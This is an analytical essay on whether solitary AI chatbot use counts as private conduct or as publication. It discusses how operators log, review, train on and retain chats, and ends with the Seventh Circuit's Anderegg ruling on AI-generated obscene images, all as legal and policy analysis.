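# Does the public-private distinction survive when a company logs every AI conversation?

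## Private conduct, publication and the third party in an AI chat

The public-private distinction holds that what people do alone, or with others who agree to it, should face looser rules than what they put before an audience. Liberal political thought relies heavily on it, as does much of the law on speech, obscenity and police searches. AI chatbots fit the distinction badly because their use can resemble private conduct and still involve a third party. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel story, or role-plays an abusive scene with the model speaking as one of the characters, may show the result to nobody. But the model usually runs on the computers of a company, the operator, which, unlike a paper diary's maker, usually keeps a log of what the user typed and what the model replied. Should lawmakers and companies govern solitary AI use like private conduct, like publication, or like neither?

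### Three senses of "private"

Privacy covers at least three things, which the philosopher Beate Roessler (2018) separates in *Three Dimensions of Privacy*. Local privacy lets people do as they like unobserved in a particular place, above all the home. Informational privacy concerns what others know about people, who want some control over that knowledge and want it to stay within limits they can expect. Decisional privacy lets people tell others that how they live is none of their concern, and they can claim it in the street as well as at home.

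Something can be private in any of these senses without being secret. Going to church is a private decision that people carry out in full view, and medical records stay private although many hospital staff know what is in them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Privacy* points out. A person can also have more of one kind of privacy than another. A man typing to a chatbot in a locked bedroom has full local privacy and may have a good claim that his fantasies are his own affair, but his informational privacy depends on a company he has never dealt with in person.

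Of the three, the home has drawn the most criticism. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon argued that appeals to domestic privacy cover up the harm that men do to women at home and encourage the state to stay out. Anita Allen, a philosopher and lawyer, granted that privacy can shield abuse but thought it a mistake to reject privacy for that reason, since the state could then inspect everything. Both positions undermine the idea that conduct is permissible just because it happens at home. A beating has a victim and writing a story may not, even if both happen in the same kitchen.

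### Publication

To publish is to make material available to someone else, though areas of law differ on how many people that takes. Legislators and courts usually treat publication more strictly than private conduct because having an audience changes the risks. Passers-by may see something they didn't choose to see. A person described in the material may lose their reputation or job without having taken part. Readers can also pass the material on, and the writer cannot take it back.

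Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis launched the American legal debate over privacy with *The Right to Privacy* (1890). They were concerned that newspapers and photography had begun to expose the details of private lives to strangers. Seventy years later, the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the court cases that followed into four kinds, including intrusion into a person's seclusion and public disclosure of embarrassing facts. These are separate wrongs, so an intruder who looks but tells no one has committed only the first. The same distinction applies between an employee who reads a user's log and one who leaks it.

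Publication can be treated more strictly and still be protected. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill conceded that publishing an opinion concerns other people and so might seem to fall under a different principle from holding one. He defended it almost as firmly because he thought freedom of expression practically inseparable from freedom of thought. But he gave some other public acts less protection. He thought the law should leave conduct alone if it injures only the person who engages in it, but might prohibit the same conduct when it is done in public and offends against decency.

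### Harm, and what is not the law's business

The usual starting point for leaving private conduct alone is Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own physical or moral good. Mill applied this equally to legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, which matters for any record that might become known. The principle protects whatever affects only the person himself, or affects others with their free and undeceived consent.

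Mill limited this to effects that are direct and "in the first instance", since almost anything a man does may affect other people through him. *On Liberty* does not discuss whether writing violent stories would be harmful to others if it made some writers more likely to attack someone, but it does discuss a similar case, drunkenness. Mill held that the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but that a man who has once committed violence when drunk may rightly be placed under a special restriction that applies only to him. Applied to fiction, this reasoning would rule out a general ban but might allow a restriction on a person whom such fiction had already moved to violence. Much then depends on evidence about the effects of writing such fiction, and on whether anyone can know in advance which writers it would make violent.

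A century later, a British government committee applied a version of the principle. By 1954 the courts were sending more than a thousand men a year to prison for homosexual acts, and the government asked a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. Its report of September 1957 held that there must remain a realm of private morality and immorality that is "not the law's business" (quoted on the UK Parliament's page on the *Wolfenden Report*). It recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults. History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond* traces the argument directly to Mill.

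The same committee wanted harsher laws against soliciting in the street. Police would no longer have to show that a prostitute's soliciting had annoyed anyone, and a third offence could bring three months in prison. The committee wanted this because it regarded visible soliciting as a public nuisance, not because it regarded prostitution as worse than before. It left the private transaction largely to conscience.

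R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, replied for the government in the Commons on 26 November 1958, according to Hansard. He accepted that conduct which is wrong but harmless to society is a matter for the individual conscience, but doubted that anyone had shown this conduct to be harmless. He also feared that many people would read repeal as approval, and that those without religion took their ideas of right and wrong from the criminal law. A motion to carry out the recommendations failed in 1960. Butler's second argument is weaker than his first, because it would justify keeping almost any prohibition that people had grown used to. The first raises questions that recur in later disputes about solitary conduct, including who has to prove harm and whether harm to a society's morals counts.

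### Information that leaves its setting

Who may know about permitted conduct is a separate question, and the most widely used theory for answering it is contextual integrity. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum tied privacy to the norms of particular social settings in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). On her account, passing on personal information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. A patient can tell a doctor about a disease without any loss of privacy, but the doctor would breach the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer.

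A complete description of such a movement has five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition a transmission principle; examples include consent, confidentiality and a judge's warrant. When a new practice changes any of the five, she presumes in favour of the old norm, then weighs the interests of those affected, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and finally the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality passes this last test because patients who fear disclosure lie to doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own.

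Chatbots strain the theory in two ways. First, it is unclear which setting a chat belongs to. A user may treat the same model as a doctor in the morning and as a co-author of horror fiction at night, and the operator logs both chats in the same way. Nissenbaum admits that many new practices have no sensible predecessor to compare them with, and proposes mapping the flow of information and weighing the values directly. Second, an operator that trains its next model on old conversations does not send them to a new recipient, so all five items can stay the same while the conversations are put to a new use that users may care about. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth item, and she is increasingly persuaded.

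Users may not have settled norms about who should receive their chatbot conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios each, in which their conversations went to some recipient for some purpose. Of the respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said so of their emails. Yet the ratings did not detectably depend on whether a hospital, an insurer or a technology company received the chats, or on whether the purpose was research or advertising. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details changed the ratings, and the effects were small. Scenarios in which users were not informed scored about four points lower out of 100. The average scenario scored 37.6. The scenarios were hypothetical,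 and people may react differently to a real recipient, but the answers look more like general distrust than like the specific norms that apply to a doctor or a priest.

### Two questions that a diary pulls apart

Whether an act may be forbidden and who may learn of it are separate questions. In everyday talk, people say "it's private" to answer both at once, and the example of a diary shows why that is careless.

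A diary is a central example of what people call private. Warren and Brandeis held that each person may ordinarily decide how far to communicate his thoughts to others, and in a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, they gave a diary entry the same protection as the finest poem. In 2001 an Ohio court nevertheless sent Brian Dalton to prison for invented stories about the abuse of children that he had written in a secret journal. His parents found the journal and gave it to the authorities, hoping to get him into treatment, according to The Village Voice's *Crime Out of Mind*, and prosecutors charged him under an obscenity statute. The Voice put the sentence at seven years, while the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him on appeal, put it at 11 in *Court Reverses Ohio Man's 11-Year Prison Term for Sexually Explicit Diary* (2004).

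HeraldNet's *Obscene writings suspect is released* (2003) reported that an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2003 because Dalton had received poor legal help before pleading guilty. That decision did not settle whether the state could punish him for what he wrote in his journal. In March 2004 the trial judge threw out the charges, writing in a ruling quoted by the ACLU of Ohio that "ideas that run through one's brain but no further" could not be the basis for a new prosecution. One trial judge's decision binds no other court, but in this case the state could not punish Dalton for writing the journal even though it had already read it.

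Conduct can also be criminal while the record of it is protected. If a diary contains a truthful account of a murder, the murder is a crime wherever it happened, but police in the United States still generally need a warrant to search the writer's house for the diary. In his discussion of poisons, Mill describes another arrangement, in which conduct is permitted but recorded. He opposed banning the sale of poisons because they have honest uses, but he accepted having the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A chatbot log resembles this register, except that it contains the full content of what someone imagined rather than one line about a transaction.

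The two questions affect each other. Butler defended the ban on homosexual acts but conceded that it helped blackmailers. Because the acts were crimes, anyone who knew about them could use that knowledge as a threat. Conversely, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in 1983 that people who cannot tell what others know about them may lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. A user may be free to write a violent story but decide not to because somebody might read the log.

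### One story in five settings

A short story in which the narrator tortures an invented neighbour can be written, word for word, in different settings. No real person appears in it.

| Setting | Who can read it | Record | Reuse | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper diary | The writer, and anyone who finds it | One copy, in the writer's hands | None, unless a finder copies it | Nobody, until someone finds it |
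| Local model, which the user has downloaded and runs on his own machine | The writer, and anyone with access to the machine | A file, if the writer saves it | None by a company | Nobody during the writing |
| Hosted chatbot, which runs on the operator's computers | Also the operator, and whoever can compel it to hand over the log | The operator's log | Possibly the training of later models | The operator, during the chat or afterwards |
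| Hosted chat that the user opens to others by a link | Also anyone who has or finds the link | The log and a web page | As before, and copying by readers | The operator, which can disable the link, and readers who complain |
| Public post | Anyone | The post and every copy of it | Quotation, reposting, training by strangers | The platform, readers and the courts, mostly after the fact |

A writer who moves from a diary to a local model has a machine write part of the story, but still shares it with no other person. Tran and colleagues note that organisations in medicine and journalism have turned to openly available models to avoid giving a company their patients' data or their own. A writer who uses a local model gains the same privacy, even if they are planning something harmful.

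Moving to a hosted chatbot may change little on the screen, but it adds a company to the conversation. Chiu and Foote (2026) distinguish horizontal privacy, between the user and the AI character, from vertical privacy, between the user and the company, and note that both now run through a single channel. They interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, programs that play a friend or partner. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew because it would not judge them, but users also withheld some things because of the company behind it. A sample of 15 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but the interviews show that people can confide in a chatbot while knowing that a third party is involved.

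It is harder to say whether the operator counts as an audience. The log may sit on a server for years without a human opening it. But the operator can refuse to continue the story, close the account or alert someone, which no maker of diaries could do. It also supplies part of the story, often for money. Mill discussed a similar figure, the keeper of a gambling-house. He was sure the law must leave the gambler alone and saw considerable force in the case for prohibiting the house, but he declined to decide whether it was right to punish the keeper while the gambler went free.

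A user who shares a conversation through a link may intend it for one friend, but the link can make it available to others. According to Tran and colleagues, researchers discovered in August 2025 that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, and passport numbers and medical records had become searchable. Conversations can also be exposed without a link. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 private chat logs open on an unprotected cloud system.

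The writer of the public post chooses to show the story to strangers, some of whom will see it without choosing to. They can copy it before anyone takes it down.

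## What the company keeps from a chat and how it is reused

Suppose a writer in the United States types the story of the tortured neighbour into ChatGPT, using a free personal account and the default settings. Nobody else sees the screen, but OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, receives and stores the text. It may check the story for misuse, show it to contractors, train a model on it or use it to choose an advertisement. The writer can refuse some of these uses, but not all.

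### What leaves the browser

The browser sends the prompt together with the user's IP address, the browser type and the time. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects device identifiers and an approximate location, and it holds the account holder's name, contact details and date of birth. OpenAI can usually connect what a user writes to an account from the first line, whereas someone who finds a paper diary on a train may not know who wrote it.

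Other companies may receive data at the same moment, because many chatbot sites carry code from advertisers, analytics firms and customer-support services. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested 20 popular chatbots for this kind of sharing. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" in the Chrome browser and recorded the traffic. Then they searched the traffic for the prompt, the reply, the web address of the chat and the user's name and email, including encoded versions of each. Seventeen of the 20 sites shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the address or identifier of the conversation. An identifier lets the recipient connect other data to the same chat, though it does not reveal what the user wrote. If anyone with the address can open the chat, the recipient can read it too.

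Three of the sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both prompt and reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service. Clarity records what appears on visitors' screens so that the site's owner can study how they use the site. On SeaArt, the recording included several sentences of role-play. Clarity also captured the user's name and email on all three sites. Their privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity.

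The best-known services shared less with other companies. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, sent a customer-support firm the user's name and email, along with a page title containing a word from the prompt. ChatGPT passed on a chat identifier but none of the prompt. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside company, though their owners, Google and Meta, run large advertising businesses.

According to PPC Land (2026), a California user filed a proposed class action, *Couture v. OpenAI*, on 13 May 2026, alleging that tracking code inside ChatGPT sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google in real time. Jazlan and colleagues saw no prompt text go from ChatGPT to either company, but they used only one short prompt per site, so their test does not rule out transfers at other times or from other parts of the site.

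Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private or temporary mode. When the researchers repeated the test in those modes, neither the content of the chat nor the user's identity reached any outside company. The notices users see when they open a private chat mostly concern retention, training and personalisation, so users would not learn of this benefit from them.

### Storage, memory and safety scores

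OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and creates no memories, and OpenAI does not train on it, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. A temporary chat can still draw on what ChatGPT has already stored about the user, unless the user turns personalisation off at the start. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one.

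Memory features carry information from one conversation into another. Users ask the chatbot to save some memories, and the operator's system infers others from past chats. The system might keep a note from the neighbour story that the user writes violent fiction, and the model could use that note when the same person asks for help with a job application. Users can switch memory off or delete particular saved memories. The record can also extend beyond chats. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, OpenAI announced an optional feature in August 2026 that records the apps and websites a person uses.

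To prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, OpenAI's policy also allows it to monitor any content users submit. Operators do much of this work with classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as violent threats. None of the privacy controls OpenAI lists turns off this monitoring. If a classifier flags a chat, a person may read it, and in some cases the operator may report the user to the police.

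A flag can also change how long the company keeps a chat. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that one operator may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for seven. OpenAI may keep content that a user has deleted if the company banned that content or the whole account for breaking its rules, and its policy gives no time limit. People who write abusive fiction are therefore more likely than most users to be unable to delete their chats, even if the fiction harmed nobody. If only the score survives, someone who reads it years later may be unable to tell whether the text was a threat or fiction.

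### Human readers

OpenAI's help page lists four reasons why its staff and contractors may read a user's chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. The company says it logs every access and restricts access to people who need it.

In September 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox used leaked documents and real prompts in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) to show how the fourth kind of reading works. He reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used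 ChatGPT for before and where they might live.

OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter first strips personal information from the chats. On its page about the filter, the company acknowledges that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Removing names helps most when the danger is that a stranger will identify the writer. It helps less if the writer objects to anyone reading the fantasy, and it may fail if the contractor knows someone who fits the remaining details.

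Other operators use human readers too. Anthropic confirmed that people read chats from users who have switched the relevant setting on, after it removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it told users that people review chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the report was published.

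Later that month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent. By October, OpenAI's help page told users that contractors might read their chats to improve its models, and asked them not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. But users have to look for that page, so it is weak evidence that they agreed to the review, and its October wording doesn't show what they knew when they typed.

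Constantin argues that European law already settles whether companies must notify users. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must inform users even if it hides their usernames from contractors.

### Which chats become training data

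The most detailed comparison of operators' terms is *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* by the French law professor Theodore Christakis (2026). It covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and settings screens collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Christakis did not audit the companies' systems, so his findings concern what the operators' terms permit. All five operators trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Only Gemini warned users about human reviewers in the interface itself.

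*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study by Jennifer King and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about training after examining the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Christakis, the study found that all six companies trained on users' chats by default and some kept the data indefinitely. The companies' opt-outs varied in how easy they were to find and how well they worked.

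Allowing or refusing training can also have effects that users don't expect. At two or more of the services Christakis examined, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once released the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out for the account. At another, agreeing to training extended storage from 30 days to five years, though users could still delete chats sooner. The table compares personal accounts at four services, using information from OpenAI, Christakis and Axios.

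| Service | Training on chats | Advertising | Private mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default; the user can opt out | Ads on the Free and Go plans in the US | Temporary chat; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Gemini | On by default; opting out generally means that the service no longer saves chats | None as of early 2026 | Temporary chat |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025; the user can opt out | None as of early 2026 | Private chat |
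| Meta AI | On by default | Meta can use chats to personalise ads across its services, but says it excludes certain topics, including health, politics and religion | Incognito Chat, which Meta has begun to roll out and designed to store nothing |

Business customers usually get stricter terms. OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default. It could therefore train on a story an employee wrote on a personal account but exclude the same story if it was written on the company's account.

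### How a model learns from a chat

Storing a chat does not change any model. To train on its logs, an operator first selects conversations, excluding those of users who have opted out, and then filters them, for instance to remove personal details or poor replies. It can then fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In one kind of fine-tuning, the operator trains the model to imitate conversations. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In another kind, people rate the model's replies, as the Project Lily contractors did, and the operator trains the model to produce replies that would earn high ratings. This method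 trains the model less to reproduce the user's prompt, which serves mainly as something to reply to. OpenAI says on its help page that it may use prompts, replies, files and images to improve its models, but doesn't specify which method it applies to which chats.

The finished model contains no file of the conversation that anyone could open. It may still have memorised parts of it, meaning that its weights make an exact sequence of words so probable that the right prompt will bring it out. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn, the chance that it will produce a passage of *n* tokens word for word is

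*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If a model assigns the tokens in a 50-token passage an average probability of 0.99, it has about a 60% chance of reproducing the passage word for word. At 0.9 the chance is about one in 200, and at 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion. Word-for-word recovery therefore requires a probability close to 1 for nearly every token, which is more likely for text that appeared many times in training than for text that appeared once.

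Commercial models do memorise some of their training data. Christakis cites a recent study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, who prompted leading closed models to reproduce thousands of words of it. This shows that a determined person can get past the operators' safeguards. The study does not give a rate for logged chats, and text that exists in many copies is much easier to extract than a conversation that took place once.

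### Does training publish the chat?

Training on a conversation amounts to publishing it, as some critics say it does, only if a stranger could get the material out of the model, at least in the sense of publishing used here. For the neighbour story, the operator would have to select the chat and leave the revealing passages in, the model would have to memorise them, and the stranger would need a prompt that brings them out. Extraction often starts from the opening words of a text. An outsider would have to guess these, so a former partner who has seen the first page would have a better chance of extracting the rest.

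The stranger would also have to recognise the output as a real user's work. A model can write a new story about a tortured neighbour for anyone who asks, and nothing in the output shows whether a user wrote it. Someone who extracts a phone number or a password can test it, but they can check a piece of fiction only if it contains verifiable details or they already have part of the original.

Someone could more plausibly recover text from the model if it appears in many chats, such as an internal document that dozens of employees paste into their prompts. A story that one person wrote once will more probably leave only a tiny change in the weights, mixed with the effects of all the other training examples. Nobody could read the story or learn who wrote it from that change.

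Ideas may be harder to protect than wording, since a model can learn a concept without memorising a sentence. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak to other users. All five replied that the risk was very low or extremely low, although ChatGPT mentioned a small chance that a later answer to someone else would echo the user's framing. These replies are poor evidence because a chatbot cannot inspect its own training, but a leak is a real possibility for a new term or an unusual plot.

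For most single chats, training a model on the text is not comparable to publishing it. The comparison holds in the rare case where a stranger can extract the text, and users usually can't find out whether this is true of their chat. The human review that may come before training is a clearer disclosure, because a contractor reads the words.

### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. Personalisation is on by default. If memory is also on, the system uses past chats and stored memories to choose the ads, according to Christakis. OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers, and users can limit what the system uses. The company may, however, receive data from advertisers about what people buy, which it uses to measure how well the ads work.

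Under this arrangement, an advertiser would not learn about the neighbour story, but the story could still influence which ad appears, and someone who saw the ad over the user's shoulder might draw conclusions from it. Advertising also gives operators a reason to keep people talking and to store more of what they say. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini, but by August Axios counted Google among the companies exploring advertising on their chatbots.

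All five operators in Christakis's study promise in some form not to sell user data, and he regards the promises as genuine. But the operators do not tell users which cloud hosts, review firms and support providers handle the text under contract, so users may not know who has read their chats.

### Deletion

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats it keeps for security or legal reasons and chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, which can happen if the user allowed training. Deleting a chat does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. OpenAI also keeps a record of the deletion request to prove that it complied.

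A court can order a company to stop deleting chats, as happened to OpenAI during its dispute with The New York Times. OpenAI told consumers that the order did not change their training settings. A user could therefore have kept a conversation out of training while OpenAI stored it for possible use in a lawsuit that did not involve the user.

Human review can also extend retention. Christakis found that reviewed chats may remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. He recommends that operators tell users, where feasible, when a conversation is sent for review. Otherwise, users cannot know whether the ordinary deletion period applies. He also proposes a "sealed mode" for sensitive subjects, with technical limits on what the operator can see.

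### Chats that users expose themselves

Shared links publish a chat more directly than training does, because they make the full text available. A researcher collected almost 100,000 of the shared ChatGPT conversations that Google indexed in 2025. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box before search engines could find it, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI removed the option. Users may well have ticked the box without realising that strangers would come across the chat, so ticking it does not show that they meant to publish it.

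Removing the option did not delete the existing copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues gathered shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini that search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. For *Chatbot Confessions*, they analysed 100,342 of them. They removed the chatbots' replies and searched the users' text for fixed patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. They then used a language model to look for less obvious disclosures, such as a mention of an illness, and to rate how sensitive and identifying each one was. The method matched human experts' judgements 77.5% of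 the time.

About 8% of the conversations (8,131) contained information that put somebody's privacy at risk. Identifiers and locations were the most common, while health and financial details each made up a few per cent. Conversations longer than 15,000 characters were risky 2.5 times as often as short ones. In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. People may become less careful as they go on, or they may add personal details once they see that the general answer does not fit their case.

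These figures don't measure how much people confide in chats they never share, because users who create a link may choose harmless conversations or remove names first. The researchers also left sexual orientation, religion and political opinion out of their categories because a program cannot judge them reliably. A chat that revealed only a violent fantasy could therefore count as safe, although its author might be more afraid of exposing the fantasy than a phone number.

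### What users expect

Americans who use ChatGPT do not generally believe that their conversations will stay private. Tran and colleagues asked 300 respondents to rate the statement that their chats would remain private on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 40, below the neutral point of 50. Respondents regarded chats as less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Almost half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, more than a quarter had used it for mental health support, and 13% had asked about legal matters.

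Only 17 respondents, or 6%, reported sexual or erotic conversations. Tran and colleagues note that studies of real chat logs find considerably more sexual role-play than their respondents reported. People may have been reluctant to mention it even in a survey, so the answers are probably least informative about the users whom disclosure would harm most.

On average, respondents were willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to give them more personal answers (mean rating 63), but not to let it access their email (17). They also disapproved, on average, of passing chats on. A user may therefore accept that ChatGPT remembers the neighbour story for the next chapter and still object when OpenAI gives it to someone else.

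Other surveys suggest that many users neither want nor understand the present arrangements. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% said that chatbot companies should never store health information. In a British study, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. People who keep using a chatbot have not necessarily accepted its terms, because although some may have decided that the help is worth the risk, others do not know what the risk is.

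## Images made on a home computer: United States v. Anderegg

A user who doesn't want a company to store their prompts can download a model and run it at home. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly did this with Stable Diffusion, which turns written prompts into pictures, and used it to make sexual images of children who do not exist. No operator received his prompts or could refuse them. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the government could not prosecute him for keeping obscene images of this kind at home. It left in place the charges of making and sending them.

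### The messages and the four charges

Investigators found Anderegg because he allegedly shared some of the images. Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's account in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. The recipient was a 15-year-old boy, according to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. In the same messages, the sender had explained how he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Meta's report went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house to which American platforms must report apparent CSAM. Police connected the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices under a warrant.

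Accounts differ on the number of images. Lee's opinion mentions hundreds and the Justice Department thousands, while The Independent reported more than 13,000 AI-generated images on the devices, not all of them sexual images of children. The number did not affect the appeal, which depended on the government's concession that the images behind the charges showed no actual child and that it could not link them to one.

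The indictment, published as the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), contains four counts.

| Charge | Dates alleged | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing an obscene image of a minor | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| Transferring obscene matter to a child under 16 | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| Producing an obscene image of a minor | 20 October to 28 December 2023 | Stands |
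| Possessing an obscene image of a minor | 20 October 2023 to 22 February 2024 | Dismissed |

The charged periods for production and possession begin 13 days after the messages to the boy, so those two charges can cover images that Anderegg never showed anyone. That makes them a test of how far the law protects what a person does alone. The four counts together carried a maximum of 70 years in prison. No jury had yet tested the allegations, and the appeals court took them as true, as courts do at this stage.

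### Obscenity and the home

American governments may ban obscenity because the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect it. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a prosecutor must satisfy all three parts of a test. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex. The work must show or describe sexual conduct, as defined by the applicable law, in a patently offensive way. And the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The story of the tortured neighbour, however cruel, could be obscene under this test only if it was also sexual.

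Anderegg's possession charge rests on section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which Congress enacted in 2003. It covers obscene pictures of any kind that show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), a petition filed with the Supreme Court in March 2026, concerns a man convicted under the same section over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer.

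Anderegg relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Georgia had convicted a man of possessing three reels of obscene film that police found in his house. It argued that it had a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, saying that the state has no business telling a man what he may read or watch "alone in his own house". This is close to Mill's harm principle. The Court added that states kept broad power to regulate obscenity outside the home. Two years later it explained that the right to possess such material in private does not depend on whether the material is obscene.

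Material made with real children is different. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to ban its sale whether or not it was obscene. Making the images harms the children, and the harm grows as this permanent record of their abuse circulates. Sales also give people a financial motive to abuse more children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession at home too. It reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the victims by destroying the market, not to regulate Osborne's thoughts, and could pursue that aim at every stage of distribution, including in the buyer's home.

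In 1996 Congress went further and banned images that merely appear to show a minor, including computer-generated ones, even if they were not obscene. The Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It had based *Ferber* on how the material was made, and making a wholly virtual image does not involve abusing a child. The Court did not rule on altered photographs of real children, which it considered closer to the material in *Ferber*.

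| Material | Keeping it at home | Selling or sending it | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene, showing adults | Protected | The government may ban it | *Stanley* |
| Made with a real child, obscene or not | The government may ban it | The government may ban it | *Ferber* and *Osborne* |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected | Generally protected | *Free Speech Coalition* |
| No real child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit's three states | The government may ban it | *Anderegg* |

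### Arguments the Supreme Court had already rejected

The Seventh Circuit had to decide whether to treat obscene virtual images like other obscenity, which people may keep at home, or like images of real children, which they may not. *Stanley* had left open whether compelling reasons could override the right to keep obscenity at home in some cases, and the government offered several. The judges compared each with the arguments that had failed in 2002, as shown in the full opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

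One argument was that offenders may use virtual images to groom children. Abusers are known to use obscene images for this. The Supreme Court had answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults simply because it may reach children. That answer applies less well to obscene images, which the law does not regard as fit for sale to adults either. But the government can punish the grooming itself, and two of the remaining charges against Anderegg concern images he allegedly sent to a boy.

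The government also argued that using such images may make sexual activity with children seem normal. In 2002 the Supreme Court had considered an older version of this argument, that virtual images whet the appetites of paedophiles, and found only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse. It left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" in a later case. The government gave the Seventh Circuit no evidence of one, and the judges' own look at the research was inconclusive.

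The government also argued that banning possession of virtual images could reduce the trade in real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible because, if buyers regarded the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child when an invented image would sell as well. The Court was reasoning about incentives and had no data on what buyers do. Some buyers may want an image precisely because a child was harmed. Virtual images would not satisfy them, but banning virtual images seems unlikely to reduce their demand for real ones.

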